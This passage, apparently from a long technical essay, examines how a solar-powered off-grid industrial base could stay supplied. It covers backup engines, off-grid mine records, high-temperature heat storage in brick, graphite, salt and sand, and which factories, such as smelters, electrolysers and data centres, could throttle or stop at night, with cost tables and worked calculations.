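The base can often manage with less backup, because the generators can run around the clock while the night battery matches supply to demand. In the Las Vegas design, suppose cloud cuts the panels' output to 8 GWh a day. At half power the base uses 12 GWh a day, so a 170 MW generator running continuously would fill the 4 GWh gap, or one closer to 200 MW after battery losses. With that much backup, the base could get through a month of thick cloud without losing its potlines. Staying at full power would take about 670 MW.

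So an operator might buy 200 MW of engines if they expect the panels to produce some power every day, or 500 MW to also cover a dust storm or a fault that shuts down the whole solar field. At $1,000 per kW, the engines would cost $200 million to $500 million, adding 3% to 8% to the cost of the panels and batteries. If the operator accepts some weeks of reduced output, multi-day shortfalls therefore do little to support premise 3, that making power continuous takes large amounts of extra equipment.

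Generators that stand idle for most of the year can fail when they are needed. According to Renew Economy's *Rinehart-backed miner achieves 90 pct renewables in June quarter*, the Australian mining town of Kalgoorlie had a serious blackout after a storm tore down transmission lines and the gas-fired backup generators failed to start. Regular test runs help, and so does buying many small machines. If one 10 MW engine out of fifty fails to start, the base loses 2% of its backup.

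### Turbine queues and the engine alternative

Large gas turbines now have long lead times. Dardour and colleagues cite five to seven years for many models, and Noble gives more than five years for large machines. In mid-2026, Mitsubishi Power was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, reports a backlog of 116 GW at GE Vernova. The wait may be shorter at Siemens Energy, where production slots were full until fiscal 2028 and those for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global.

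Panels and batteries take one to two years to build once permits and any grid connection are in place, so a base that ordered everything on the same day could run on them for several years before its turbines arrived.

An automated industry would want to make its own turbines, which could be hard for some of the same reasons that there is a queue to buy them. Noble thinks the queue comes from shortages of castings, factory space, assembly capacity and skilled workers, rather than from limits in the technology. Robots could supply the labour, but the hottest blades need specialised casting and heat-resistant coatings, and Noble warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly could shorten the life of the parts.

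Smaller machines avoid much of this. Noble puts the wait for small turbines at 18 to 36 months. Piston engines have no blades in the hot gas and are made with methods close to those used for truck and ship engines, so they are much easier for a young industrial base to copy. The Kentucky utility EKPC wants them for the same job on its grid. In an article included in EKPC's *PSC Request 6 Supplemental Response*, Aaron Larson writes that modern engines respond quickly and can burn several fuels.

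### What off-grid mines keep their engines for

Several mines in Western Australia run mostly on wind, solar and batteries, with no grid connection. Their records are the best evidence of how such systems perform in practice, rather than in models.

| | Bellevue (gold) | Mt Weld (rare earths) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 27 MW | 7 MW |
| Wind turbines | 24 MW | 24 MW |
| Battery | 15 MW, 33 MWh | 12 MW, 12 MWh |
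| Engines | 24 MW | 16 MW, gas |

Bellevue has run for increasingly long periods without its engines. In 2025 it did so for 58 consecutive hours in June, 84 in August and 101 in November, according to Hill, in *Remote gold mine sources 88 pct of its power needs*. In 2026 it reached 155 hours, or nearly six and a half days. Parker (2026), in *Off-grid mine runs solely on renewables for nearly a week*, notes that the power station's designers aimed for at least 80% renewable energy and that good weather helped it exceed that.

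The mine's share of renewable power varies a lot. It reached 93.8% in February 2026 (pv magazine, *Remote operations emerge as proving ground for high renewables future*, 2026) and, by Bellevue Gold's own figure (2026), 85.2% over the first quarter. It then dropped to 75% in the winter quarter (Williamson, *Off-grid gold mine achieves 75 per cent wind and solar share*, 2026), whereas Hill's monthly figures for July to September 2025 average about 86%. This 11-point gap between two winters is a good reason to distrust any design based on a single year of weather, although higher demand at the mine or a broken turbine could also explain part of it.

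Mt Weld's owner, Lynas (2026), reports an even higher renewable share, averaging 93% in the first half of 2026 against a target of 70%. According to Renew Economy's *Gina Rinehart-backed miner achieves remarkable 95.7 pct renewable share in March quarter*, the wind turbines produced more at night than the company expected. Two small synchronous condensers help keep the supply stable when the engines are off.

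Both mines still have engines. Bellevue needs its 24 MW of engines because its battery lasts little more than two hours at full output, and the wind can drop for longer than that after dark. With the engines, Bellevue needs only a few hours of storage, whereas a firm solar plant needs most of a day's worth. This arrangement depends on buying fuel. A base that made its own fuel would do better with a larger battery, so that its engines ran for fewer hours.

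Engines can also fail when they are needed most. The power company EDL describes a period of low wind at a mine where five gas generators were carrying most of a 12.5 MW load. A large machine started unexpectedly, the generators overloaded, and all five tripped. The battery was in grid-forming mode and picked up the load at once, so the mine lost no power. The station was back to normal within 20 minutes.

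The mines are tiny next to a 1 GW base, and most of their power goes to crushing rock, which is easy to restart. The iron ore company Fortescue is speeding up work on a larger off-grid system with up to 5 GWh of batteries, ESS News reports. But some buyers have chosen gas because of the price. A state-owned utility in Queensland had promised 650 MW of renewables to power five coal mines, but in December 2026 it judged that supplying even one of them with renewables would be too expensive (Williamson 2026, *Queensland utility backflips on powering coal mine*).

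### Overbuilding against long-duration storage

Researchers disagree about how much long-duration storage a system powered by sun and wind needs. The International Energy Agency's solar research programme thinks it needs very little, because overbuilding solar and wind can replace most of it. *Firm Power Generation 2026* (Abramowitz, Amaro e Silva et al., 2026) proposes covering the rare periods when sun and wind are both weak with a small share of generators burning renewable fuel.

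Others give storage and firm generation a larger role. Dardour and colleagues, whose model includes only solar panels, wind turbines and lithium batteries, say that covering multi-day or seasonal gaps requires more than short-duration storage. They list pumped hydro, compressed air, flow batteries and stored heat as options, along with hydroelectric, geothermal and biofuel plants. They think that where sun and wind are poor, a single project that tries to firm its own output may not be the cheapest way to get reliable power.

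How to cover cloudy weeks and winters depends largely on the price of storage. *The design space for long-duration energy storage in decarbonized power systems* (Sepulveda et al., 2021) modelled American grids with no carbon emissions and found that storage has to cost less than about $20 per kWh of capacity to cut the total cost of electricity by 10% or more. To replace nuclear and other firm low-carbon plants entirely, it has to cost about $1 per kWh.

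Iron-air batteries would barely meet the $20 threshold if Form Energy hits its target, and would miss it at $50. Hydrogen caverns come much closer to $1. A base in northern Europe therefore has good reason to locate above a salt deposit, because it has to get through a real winter. A base in the Omani desert can spend the money on solar panels and a few hundred megawatts of engines instead.

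## Storing heat for furnaces and kilns

Many of the base's factories would use electricity from batteries, iron-air cells or fuel tanks only to make something hot. Such a factory can instead heat a stack of bricks at noon and blow air through them at midnight to recover the heat. This costs a fraction of what a battery costs, provided that the bricks can deliver heat at a high enough temperature for the process.

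### Why heat is cheaper to store than electricity

A lithium battery needs refined metals, thin coated foils and sealed cells, because it stores energy in a chemical reaction that has to reverse thousands of times. A heat store needs a heavy material that survives high temperatures, some insulation and an electric heater, which turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. The formula for its capacity is:

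stored heat = mass × specific heat × temperature range

*Recycling of Waste Refractories from Failure Mechanisms to High-Value Regeneration Pathways* lists the specific heat of magnesia brick, a common furnace lining, as 1,130 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. A tonne of this brick therefore releases 1.13 billion joules of heat, or 314 kWh, as it cools from 1,500 °C to 500 °C. A tonne of good lithium iron phosphate cells holds about 175 kWh of electricity.

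Graphite holds more heat. Its specific heat rises from about 700 J/kg·K at room temperature to around 2,000 J/kg·K when it is very hot, so a tonne cooling from 2,000 °C to 1,000 °C releases about 560 kWh.

The usable temperature range depends on the process being heated. If a process needs air at 1,000 °C and the whole stack cools evenly from 1,500 °C, the bricks can give up only half of that 314 kWh before the air is too cool. Designers get more usable heat from the bricks by blowing cold air in at one end, so that the bricks there cool completely while those near the outlet stay hot. *Comprehensive review of dynamical simulation models of packed-bed systems* explains that a material that conducts heat poorly works best here because it keeps the hot and cold zones separate.

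Stack, Curtis and Forsberg (2019) proposed a brick heat store for industry in *Performance of firebrick resistance-heated energy storage for industrial heat applications*. *Effects of firebricks for industrial process heat*, by Jacobson, Sambor and colleagues, quotes that work's cost estimate of $10.75 per kWh of heat for a 250 MWh store, at 2018 prices. The bricks account for only about $2 of this, while the transformer accounts for more than half because the store charges at 75 MW. Enlarging the store without raising its charging power would cost only about $3 per added kWh, for more bricks, insulation and casing.

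Jacobson and colleagues use $6 per kWh in their model, but according to pv magazine's *Firebrick thermal energy storage could reach 170 GW in the U.S* (2024), this figure comes from a claim by the manufacturer Rondo Energy that bricks cost a tenth as much as batteries. Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *Techno-economic Analysis of High-Temperature Thermal Energy Storage for On-Demand Heat and Power*, calculated $7 to $40 for a range of materials. Even $40 is less than a third of the $125 to $140 per kWh that an installed battery costs.

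### Brick, graphite, salt and sand

Factories have only recently started to buy these stores. In *Thermal batteries aren’t coming. They’re already here*, Rosenow (2026) found that 51 of 80 listed projects were in operation, half of them less than two years old. Most hold between 1 and 100 MWh, and many needed grants.

Rondo's design heats bricks with glowing electric elements. According to company figures in *Thermal energy storage tech analysis* (Critchley, 2026), the bricks reach 1,500 °C, air leaves the store at over 1,000 °C, and the store loses less than 1% of its heat a day. The largest unit holds 100 MWh and makes steam for an oil producer in California. It replaced one gas boiler and charges from a 20 MW solar array, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Largest Battery Made of Bricks Turns On in California* (2025).

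That array has no grid connection, so the Californian site is a small working example of how an off-grid base could supply heat. However, the oil producer still has other gas boilers (Latitude Media, *What Rondo’s first full-size unit means for heat batteries*), so a cloudy week would not stop its work. Rondo Energy (2025) reported a round-trip efficiency above 97% after ten weeks.

A rough calculation suggests the 1% daily loss is plausible. At 314 kWh per tonne, storing 100 MWh takes about 320 tonnes of brick, which would fill a cube a little over five metres wide if air channels took up 30% of it. Losing 1% a day means losing an average of 42 kW through about 170 square metres of surface, and about a metre of ceramic fibre would limit the loss to that rate. A store ten times as large has less surface per tonne of brick, so it could keep the loss to 1% a day with insulation less than half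 as thick.

Air much above 1,000 °C is harder to supply, because ordinary heating elements fail quickly at around 1,500 °C. The company Electrified Thermal Solutions avoids separate elements by adding a little nickel oxide to some of its bricks, which makes them conduct electricity and heat themselves. Forsberg (2026), in *Electrified Thermal Solutions*, describes a 20 MWh pilot plant in Texas that started in February 2026, with bricks at up to 1,800 °C and air at up to 1,600 °C. Forsberg co-invented the brick and earns royalties from it. The pilot's 1 MW supply takes twenty hours to fill the store, so the plant is a better test of the temperatures than of the fast daytime charging that a solar base would need.

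Graphite can get hotter still. Antora Energy's blocks can reach 2,400 °C, according to Bonner (2026) in *Antora Energy announces 5.8GWh ‘multi-day’ thermal energy storage project in Kansas, US*. They glow white-hot, and a factory can use the radiation directly or boil water with it. Hot graphite burns in air, so the blocks have to be kept in an inert gas.

Antora has built by far the largest of these plants, a 5 GWh store at a biofuel refinery in South Dakota. Antora (2026) reported in May that the store was already delivering heat, less than a year after construction began, and would be fully operational later in the year. It supplies 50 MW, so a full charge lasts 100 hours, most of a five-day shortfall. Antora's chief executive would not tell Pfankuch, a reporter in South Dakota, how much it cost. The design study *Technoeconomic Analysis of Thermal Energy Grid Storage Using Graphite and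 Tin* (2021) estimated that a different graphite store would cost under $20 per kWh of electricity delivered, or roughly $10 per kWh of heat.

Molten salt is the oldest high-temperature option. Pumps move a mixture of sodium and potassium nitrate from a tank at about 290 °C, through a heater, to a second tank at up to 565 °C. A tonne of salt holds only about 115 kWh. The salt breaks down if it gets much hotter than 565 °C, and it freezes at around 240 °C, which can block the pipes. Solar-thermal power stations, which heat the salt with mirrors, have stored gigawatt-hours this way for years. Factory units are much smaller, such as the 56 MWh one that Rosenow visited at a food-ingredients plant in Hungary.

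Sand and crushed rock are cheaper than any of these and hold about as much heat per degree as brick. Most such stores deliver heat below 600 °C because their steel pipes and fans weaken above that. The Finnish company Polar Night Energy has a 100 MWh store of crushed soapstone running in Pornainen and plans a 250 MWh one.

| Design | Delivery temperature | Heat lost per day | Round-trip efficiency as heat | Cost per kWh of heat | Largest plant running by 2026 |
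|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick | Over 1,000 °C (maker); 1,600 °C in a pilot (inventor) | Under 1% (maker) | Over 97% (maker) | $6 to $11 (estimates) | 100 MWh |
| Graphite | About 1,500 °C possible; mostly steam so far | 1% (design study) | No public figure | About $10 (design study) | 5 GWh, partly running in May |
| Molten salt | Up to about 550 °C | About 1% | Over 95% | $20 to $30 | 56 MWh at a factory; several GWh at solar-thermal plants |
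| Sand or rock | Up to about 600 °C | 1% to 2% | About 90% | $10 to $25 | 100 MWh |

The losses, efficiencies and costs for salt and sand are rough engineering estimates. Independent measurements are scarce for all the newer designs, but a store that empties every night can tolerate higher heat losses than expected. When Jacobson and colleagues raised the daily loss in their model from 1% to 5%, bricks still lowered the cost of energy in the United States.

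Storing heat for the winter is harder. A store that loses 1% of its remaining heat each day loses a quarter of its heat in a month and more than four-fifths in six months.

### Matching stores to processes

Drying uses air or steam below about 200 °C, which all four designs can supply. At the lower end of that range, a heat pump can be more efficient because it moves heat instead of making it, delivering two or three units of heat for each unit of electricity. It may be cheapest to run the heat pump by day and store the heat in a tank of hot water.

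Stored heat also suits alumina refineries, which make the aluminium oxide that smelters use. They dissolve ore in caustic soda at roughly 150 to 270 °C, mostly using steam, which heat stored in salt or sand can produce. The last step bakes the product at about 1,000 °C and needs air heated by hot brick.

Cement is more difficult to make with stored heat. More than half of a cement plant's heat goes into calcination, which breaks limestone down into lime and carbon dioxide at about 900 °C. Air at 1,000 °C can cool by only 100 degrees before it is no hotter than the limestone, while air at 1,600 °C can cool by 700 degrees, so the plant needs only a seventh as much. The kiln then has to reach 1,450 °C, which is close to the limit of the hottest stores.

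The cement maker Holcim plans to install two of Electrified Thermal Solutions' heat stores, according to Canary Media's *In a first, cement giant to tap thermal batteries for cleaner heat*. Siam Cement already has a Rondo unit at a factory in Thailand. But a heat store at a cement works might make only steam, and no company has reported firing a whole kiln with one.

Steelmakers reheat slabs to about 1,200 °C before rolling them into sheets or beams. Air from the conductive bricks is hot enough, but its oxygen would turn more of the steel's surface to scale, so a designer might circulate nitrogen instead. Glass melts at around 1,500 °C, so air at 1,600 °C could transfer very little heat before cooling to the temperature of the glass. Stored heat could probably supply only part of the heat needed, with electrodes in the molten glass supplying the rest.

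Glassmakers already store heat in firebrick. Many of their fuel-burning furnaces pass exhaust at up to 1,500 °C through stacks of it, then reverse the flow about every half hour so that the bricks warm the incoming air. The bricks survive this cycling, but a multi-day store would have to hold heat far longer.

Because of these difficulties, some analysts limit heat stores to easier jobs. *An advanced reliability reserve incentivizes flexibility investments while safeguarding the electricity market* considers heat only up to 500 °C and leaves out the metals and minerals industries, because they mostly need heat directly in the process rather than as steam.

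Suppose 200 MW of the 1 GW base's load is heat that a store can supply. Supplying it through a fourteen-hour night takes 2,800 MWh of storage. Lithium batteries would cost about $460 million, whereas heat stores at $10 to $40 per kWh would cost $28 million to $112 million. The saving is useful, but it is only 5% to 7% of the $6.3 billion cost of a firm gigawatt.

Jacobson and colleagues found a smaller effect when they modelled 149 countries running entirely on wind, water and sun. Adding firebricks cut the battery capacity needed by 14.5%, but the total cost of energy by only 1.8%. A solar base would probably gain more, because it relies on its batteries every night, while those countries can also draw on wind and hydroelectric dams.

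### Where stored heat fails

Hot air can't replace the current in an aluminium smelter. Stored heat could in principle keep the molten bath from freezing while the current is off, but it would have to reach each of several hundred pots at above 960 °C, through walls that must lose heat during normal operation.

An arc furnace also needs electricity for the final stage, because steel melts at around 1,500 °C and the arc is far hotter than any brick. Stored heat can preheat the scrap. Heating a tonne to 600 °C takes about 100 kWh, roughly a quarter of the heat needed to melt it.

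Chipmaking tools need electricity for their pumps, lasers and plasma, so the only thing a fab can usefully store is cold. Its chillers can cool a large tank of water during the day, and pumps can circulate it at night with the chillers off. A tonne of water that warms by 8 degrees absorbs about 9 kWh of heat and saves perhaps 2 kWh of electricity, so the tank has to be big, but water is cheap. A data centre can do the same.

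Turning stored heat back into electricity usually wastes more than half of it. Antora does this with thermophotovoltaic cells, which are solar cells that face glowing graphite instead of the sun. Peng and colleagues put their efficiency at 20% to 50%. In their model, storage adds $34 to each MWh of heat but $90 to each MWh of electricity, excluding the cost of charging. The comparable figure for a lithium battery that runs every night is about $57, so batteries remain the better choice for overnight power.

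The comparison is closer for rare cloudy weeks. A graphite store at $20 per kWh of electricity and 40% to 50% efficiency would roughly match what Form Energy hopes to achieve with iron-air batteries. Forsberg expects more than 60% efficiency from a large gas turbine that runs on air heated by hot bricks, but nobody has demonstrated this.

A factory that needs both heat and power can avoid most of the waste by running steam from a Rondo store through a turbine and then using it to heat the process. This typically gives four units of heat for each unit of electricity.

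### Using the furnace's own lining

Every furnace already contains a heat store in its brick lining. The same formula shows how much time it buys:

cooling time = mass × specific heat × temperature drop ÷ rate of heat loss

In a furnace with 500 tonnes of hot brick, cooling the brick by 100 degrees releases about 16 MWh. If the furnace loses 2 MW through its walls and openings, this heat covers the losses for eight hours, or sixteen if the losses are halved. The actual time is shorter because the inner surface cools first and heat from deeper in the brick takes time to reach it.

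A furnace that has to stay hot through power cuts needs heavy brick on the inside to store heat and fibre behind it to slow the loss. *Numerical model of a top-blown rotary converter preheating and charge heating* lists the properties of a dense alumina brick and a ceramic fibre blanket at 1,000 °C. The blanket conducts about a fifth as much heat as the brick but has less than a twentieth of its density, so it insulates well but stores almost no heat.

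During normal running, extra insulation also makes the brick in front of it hotter all the way through, so molten glass or slag corrodes the brick faster.

Aluminium pots are the hardest case. The current heats the bath even when it needs no more heat, and a crust of frozen bath protects the side walls from corrosion. Insulation that cut a pot's heat loss from 0.8 MW to 0.6 MW would extend the time before the bath froze by a third, or a little over half an hour. But at normal current the retained 0.2 MW would overheat the bath and melt the crust, so the operators would have to redesign the pot or run it at lower power.

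Adjustable insulation avoids this problem. Operators can let heat escape during normal running. When the power fails, they can close dampers, stop any cooling air that the walls can do without, and spread more cover over the pots. Robots could do all of this within minutes, using little material.

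## Which factories should stop when the sun sets

Batteries, hot bricks and tanks of methanol can keep a factory running after the solar panels stop producing power. The base can also switch some factories off at sunset, so it doesn't have to store power for them.

Load flexibility is the ability to change when or how fast a plant uses electricity without damaging the plant or its product. Operators can stop a plant completely, as they do with an arc furnace between batches. They can throttle it, running it at lower power and usually lower output. Or they can reschedule its work, doing less at night and more by day so that weekly output stays the same. Rescheduling requires spare capacity, because a plant that already runs at full capacity around the clock has no time to catch up.

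### Idle factories or firm power

A factory that runs only in daylight needs fewer panels and hardly any batteries. But it makes perhaps a third of what it could, so the base would need about three to match one that runs day and night. The choice depends on how the factory's cost compares with that of the power system needed to run it all night.

A short formula compares the two. Let *k* be the plant's yearly fixed cost for each kW of electricity it draws at full load. This covers repayments on the purchase price and any upkeep that doesn't depend on how much the plant runs. Let *u* be the share of the year for which it runs. A plant that draws 1 kW all year uses 8.76 MWh, so:

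cost per MWh used = k ÷ (8.76 × u) + price of electricity per MWh

Running longer spreads the fixed cost over more MWh, but the electricity becomes more expensive because some of it has to be firm.

In the Las Vegas example from IRENA's model, raw solar power costs $43.50 per MWh at a capacity factor of 25.7%, and firm power at 95% reliability costs $113.20. The two choices tie when:

k ÷ (8.76 × 0.257) + 43.5 = k ÷ (8.76 × 0.95) + 113.2

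This gives a *k* of about $215 per kW a year. A plant should stop at night if its fixed costs are lower than this and buy firm power if they are higher. If the owner repays the purchase price over 20 years at 5% interest and spends 2% of it a year on upkeep, *k* is about a tenth of the price. The break-even purchase price is then roughly $2,150 per kW of load.

The daylight option improves if the base adds extra panels. Panels rarely reach their rated output, so a factory with 1 kW of panels per kW of load hardly ever runs at full power. With 1.5 kW of panels per kW of load, and a tenth of their output discarded, it would run for the equivalent of 35% of the year at full power on electricity that costs $48 per MWh. The break-even point with firm power would then rise to about $310. A small battery that extended the working day into the evening could move it again.

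Cheaper panels and batteries have the opposite effect and lower the tie. Dardour and colleagues expect firm power in Las Vegas to fall to $77 per MWh by 2030 and raw solar power to $29, which would bring the tie down from $215 to about $150. At their site in Hebei, in northern China, firm power already costs $54 and raw solar power $26, and the tie is near $75. An industry that makes batteries that cheaply would probably build its factories cheaply too, so the ranking of plants would change less than one would expect from these figures.

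*Decarbonising heavy industry operations with low-cost onsite photovoltaics and battery storage* (2026) found that load flexibility could cut electricity costs by up to 80% at industrial sites with their own panels and batteries, while expected falls in panel and battery prices would cut them by only 41%. The Las Vegas prices imply a comparable saving of 62% for a factory that works only in daylight. But these savings are on electricity alone, and an expensive factory can lose far more by standing idle.

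### Where each plant falls

Aluminium smelters are on the expensive side of the line. Rio Tinto's expansion of its AP60 smelter in Quebec cost $1.5 billion (Windpress, *Rio Tinto commissions $1.5 billion AP60 smelter expansion in Quebec*) and added about 160,000 tonnes of metal a year (Creamer Media, *AP60 low-carbon aluminium smelter expansion, Canada*). Smelting takes 12 to 15 MWh per tonne (SMM, *Indonesia's Aluminum Industry Expansion Hinges on Reliable Electricity Supply*), so the new pots draw around 250 MW. The expansion therefore cost about $6,000 per kW, or a little over $4,000 if the $1.5 billion is in Canadian dollars.

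The other capital costs in this table are rough estimates. The last two columns use the Las Vegas prices, with 1 kW of panels per kW of load for the daylight option.

| Plant | Capital cost per kW of load | Fixed cost *k* per kW a year | Cost per MWh used, daylight only | Cost per MWh used, firm power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrolyser (Chinese-made) | $500 | $50 | $66 | $119 |
| Arc furnace and casting machines | $2,500 | $250 | $155 | $143 |
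| Aluminium smelter | $6,000 | $600 | $310 | $185 |
| AI data centre, including chips | $45,000 | $11,000 | $4,900 | $1,400 |
| Chip fab | $200,000 | $30,000 | $13,400 | $3,700 |

(The yearly share is higher for data centres and fabs because AI chips last perhaps five years and chipmaking tools about ten.)

The factories differ so widely that errors in the estimates hardly affect the choice at either extreme. Electrolysers should run only in daylight, though at Western prices of around $2,000 per kW they are close to break-even, as are arc furnaces. Idling a fab every night would more than triple the cost of each hour it runs, to save on electricity that is a tiny part of that cost. Chinese smelters may cost as little as $1,200 per kW, in which case stopping them at night would save money at Las Vegas power prices but not at Hebei's.

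The same figures can be used to decide how much reliability to buy for each plant. Extra power lowers a plant's average cost per MWh if it costs less than that average. At the cheapest Chinese sites, going from 97% to 99% reliability costs about $480 per added MWh, which is well worth paying for a data centre at $1,400 per MWh but far too much for a smelter at $185. The smelter needs guaranteed power only to keep its pots from freezing.

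### How far a smelter can turn down

A smelter is too expensive to stop every night, and it would freeze if it did. Throttling is more promising, although heat limits it.

*Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells* (Wong, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators have two controls, the current through the whole line and the height of the carbon anodes in each pot. A wider gap between the anodes and the molten metal adds electrical resistance, so the same current produces more heat. Too much heat melts the frozen crust that protects the side walls, and too little freezes the bath. In some early trials, cryolite froze onto the bottoms of the pots and made them unstable.

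Suppose half of a pot's power drives the chemical reaction and half escapes as heat. If operators cut the current by 20%, the reaction needs 20% less power, but the pot loses as much heat as before, so they raise the anodes to replace that heat. Total power therefore falls by only 10%, while metal output falls by 20%. The smelter can save more power for a few hours by letting the pots cool slightly, and operators usually combine the two methods.

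Longer cuts are possible too. In 2011, two faults in the substation at the Dunkerque smelter in France limited its current to 285,000 amps, about 20% below normal. *Low Power Operation at Aluminium Dunkerque Smelter* (Peyneau, Fiot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the smelter ran that way for eight months with satisfactory results. This shows that pots can settle at a lower current, but it is weaker evidence that they can move between two currents every day.

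TRIMET's smelter in Essen, Germany, comes closer to what a solar base would need. NRW.Energy4Climate's *Flexible electrolysis process for aluminium by TRIMET* describes how the company fitted 120 of its 360 pots with adjustable heat exchangers. These let more heat escape when the current is high and less when it is low, which keeps the pots' temperature steady. TRIMET also rerouted conductors to stop the changing magnetic field from disturbing the molten metal. Since May 2019, the converted pots have been able to draw 25% more or less power than normal for up to two days. As a last resort, the line can also stop completely for 90 minutes. TRIMET's sites had to do this 31 times in June 2019.

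The conversion cost about €36 million (AlCircle's *Trimet Aluminium starts trial operation of its 'virtual battery'*), or €400,000 per MW of normal load. At the same rate, converting a 540 MW potline like Alba's would cost €216 million. The line could then draw 675 MW for ten hours of daylight and 405 MW for fourteen hours of night, which averages only 4% below normal. It would need 1,890 MWh less from storage each night, and batteries to supply that much would cost about $310 million. The heat exchangers would therefore save a modest amount of money, but only if the pots could withstand the full swing in power every day for years.

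### Stopping for the winter instead

*Can industrial overcapacity enable seasonal flexibility in electricity use?* (2025) argues that smelters are better suited to slow changes in electricity use than to daily ones. Lyu, Li and colleagues linked an hourly model of China's power system to a model of smelters that includes shutdown and restart costs. In their main scenario for 2050, the smelters run near full power from late March to early November and stop almost completely from mid-November to mid-March, while stockpiled metal meets winter demand.

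This takes about 1.4 tonnes of smelting capacity for every tonne of yearly demand, so 30% of the capacity goes unused over the year. In the model, production costs still fall by 9%, because the smelters avoid the most expensive electricity of the year. Letting the pots vary their power freely, with no restart costs, hardly increased the savings for the power system. But China's grid has wind, hydroelectric dams and other power stations at night, so daily flexibility would be worth more to a base that runs on solar panels.

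Stockpiling metal made in summer is a compact way to shift electricity use out of winter. The 1 GW base's winter deficit is about 1,000 GWh, the electricity needed to make roughly 74,000 tonnes of aluminium. That much aluminium would form a solid cube 30 metres on each side, and it would keep for years.

New Zealand has tried a partial version of this. Rio Tinto wound down a third of its Tiwai Point smelter in June 2024 during a national power shortage and ran the plant at a reduced rate for a year. This freed 500 GWh, according to Argus Media's *Rio Tinto Al output cut lifts New Zealand power supply* (2025). The amount equals half of the base's winter deficit.

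Restarting is affordable if it happens once a year and goes to plan. Lyu and colleagues assume a restart cost of about €14,000 per MW, based on recent Chinese cases, and also test a pessimistic €97,000. Spread over eight months of operation, these costs add roughly €2 to €16 per MWh.

The spare pots are the larger expense for a new base. China will have them anyway, because recycled metal is expected to replace much of what its smelters make, but a growing base would have to build them. At $6,000 per kW, they would add about $30 to each MWh the smelter used. Overbuilding panels to cover December adds about $33 at average American sunshine, so the two options cost nearly the same. Cheap Chinese-style pots would favor stopping. Lyu and colleagues reason similarly about recycling plants, which they assume run constantly because new equipment has to earn back its cost.

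### Plants that follow the wind and sun

Some processes are much easier to vary. Zinc plants also extract metal with an electric current, but from a watery solution at moderate temperatures, so nothing freezes when the current drops. At Budel in the Netherlands, Nyrstar installed more electrolysis capacity than it needs on average. According to DNV's *Unlocking industrial flexibility*, this extra capacity gives the plant about 70 MW of flexible load and three to four days of storage. The plant can respond within minutes and saves over 6% on energy.

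The largest test of a factory built around variable power is at Chifeng in Inner Mongolia, where the wind-turbine maker Envision makes hydrogen and combines it with nitrogen to produce ammonia. Global Neighbours' *Potentially Disruptive Green Ammonia Project Officially Starts Production* lists 1.43 GW of wind and solar power and 680 MWh of storage. Radar measures approaching wind and cloud several kilometres away, and a control system adjusts the factory's load to match. The electrolysers respond within five minutes, according to China Policy's *world's largest 'off-grid' green hydrogen and ammonia plant opens in Chifeng*.

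The battery is small for a plant of this size. Making the stated 320,000 tonnes of ammonia a year takes perhaps 365 MW on average, so the 680 MWh battery could run the plant for less than two hours. Per kW of average load, the plant has less than a tenth of the battery capacity that the firm solar design for Las Vegas needs. Wind at night explains part of the difference, and flexible electrolysers explain much of the rest.

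When power is plentiful, Chifeng's air-separation unit also makes extra liquid nitrogen, which is stored in tanks, as the Ammonia Energy Association's *Envision* describes. The tanks are far cheaper than batteries, and the stored nitrogen can supply the ammonia reactor when the separation unit slows down later.

Caixin's *Potentially Disruptive Green Ammonia Project Officially Starts Production* (2025) reports that electricity at Chifeng costs 0.2 yuan (3 US cents) per kWh, nearly 60% less than local industry pays for grid power. An AI-generated summary beside the article adds that the plant lost money in its trial phase and had to buy grid power during three days with no wind and little sun. That seems to conflict with Mission Possible Partnership, which promotes clean industrial projects and describes the site as 100% off-grid. A base with no grid connection would have had to shut the plant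 down or run engines for those three days.

Envision shipped its first commercial cargo in February 2026 and said in November that the plant was producing 320,000 tonnes a year (Pollution Online's *Envision Green Ammonia Successfully Fuels The World's First VLAC* (2026)). This is good evidence that a factory can run on variable power at industrial scale. The evidence would be stronger with a record of how many hours the electrolysers run, which is *u* in the break-even formula. A much smaller British plant, designed to test flexible ammonia production, made its first product in June 2026, according to STFC's *A major milestone for the ASPIRE project team* (2026).

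### Slowing a data centre down

Data centres are expensive to leave idle, but they are technically flexible. An AI training run can save its progress and pause, though answering users is harder to delay. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait.

Slowing all the chips down loses less computing than switching some of them off for the same power saving. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If both fall by 10%, power falls to about 0.9 × 0.9², or 73% of its original level. With memory and cooling included, running 10% slower might save a quarter of the power.

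Slowing a data centre down a little loses about $500 of computing for each MWh saved, at a fixed cost of $11,000 per kW a year. A battery supplies a MWh at night for about $65, so the data centre should run at full speed every night. In a rare cloudy week, the alternatives are extra panels and batteries at $480 per MWh or a gas turbine at $650 before fuel, so it should slow down a little in the worst weather. Even that may not be worthwhile if its work is worth much more than its hardware costs.

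### Sizing the base twice

Suppose the 1 GW base is in Las Vegas and has three groups of loads.

- **Always on, 300 MW.** Data centres, fabs and the gas plants, pumps and controls that support them.
- **Throttled, 400 MW.** A smelter with adjustable heat exchangers, which draws 500 MW for ten hours of daylight and 300 MW at night.
- **Daylight only, 300 MW.** Electrolysers, arc furnaces and machines that crush ore.

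If every load gets firm power at 95% reliability, the base needs 6.3 GW of panels and 23 GWh of batteries. At the American prices in IRENA's model, they cost about $9.3 billion.

If the base sorts its loads, only 600 MW has to run through the night. Firm power for that load takes 3.8 GW of panels and 14 GWh of batteries. On an average day, those panels would produce nearly 9 GWh more than that load needs, about twice what the smelter's extra daytime load and the daylight-only plants would use. But most of the surplus comes between March and October, so the sorted design includes another 0.7 GW of panels for the darker months.

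| | Every load firm | Loads sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 6.3 GW | 4.5 GW |
| Batteries | 23 GWh | 14 GWh |
| Cost of panels and batteries | $9.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Output of always-on plants, as a share of full output | 95% | 95% |
| Output of the smelter | 95% | About 90% |
| Output of daylight-only plants | 95% | About 30% |

(The sorted column is a hand calculation from typical monthly sunshine. An hourly model would give somewhat different figures.)

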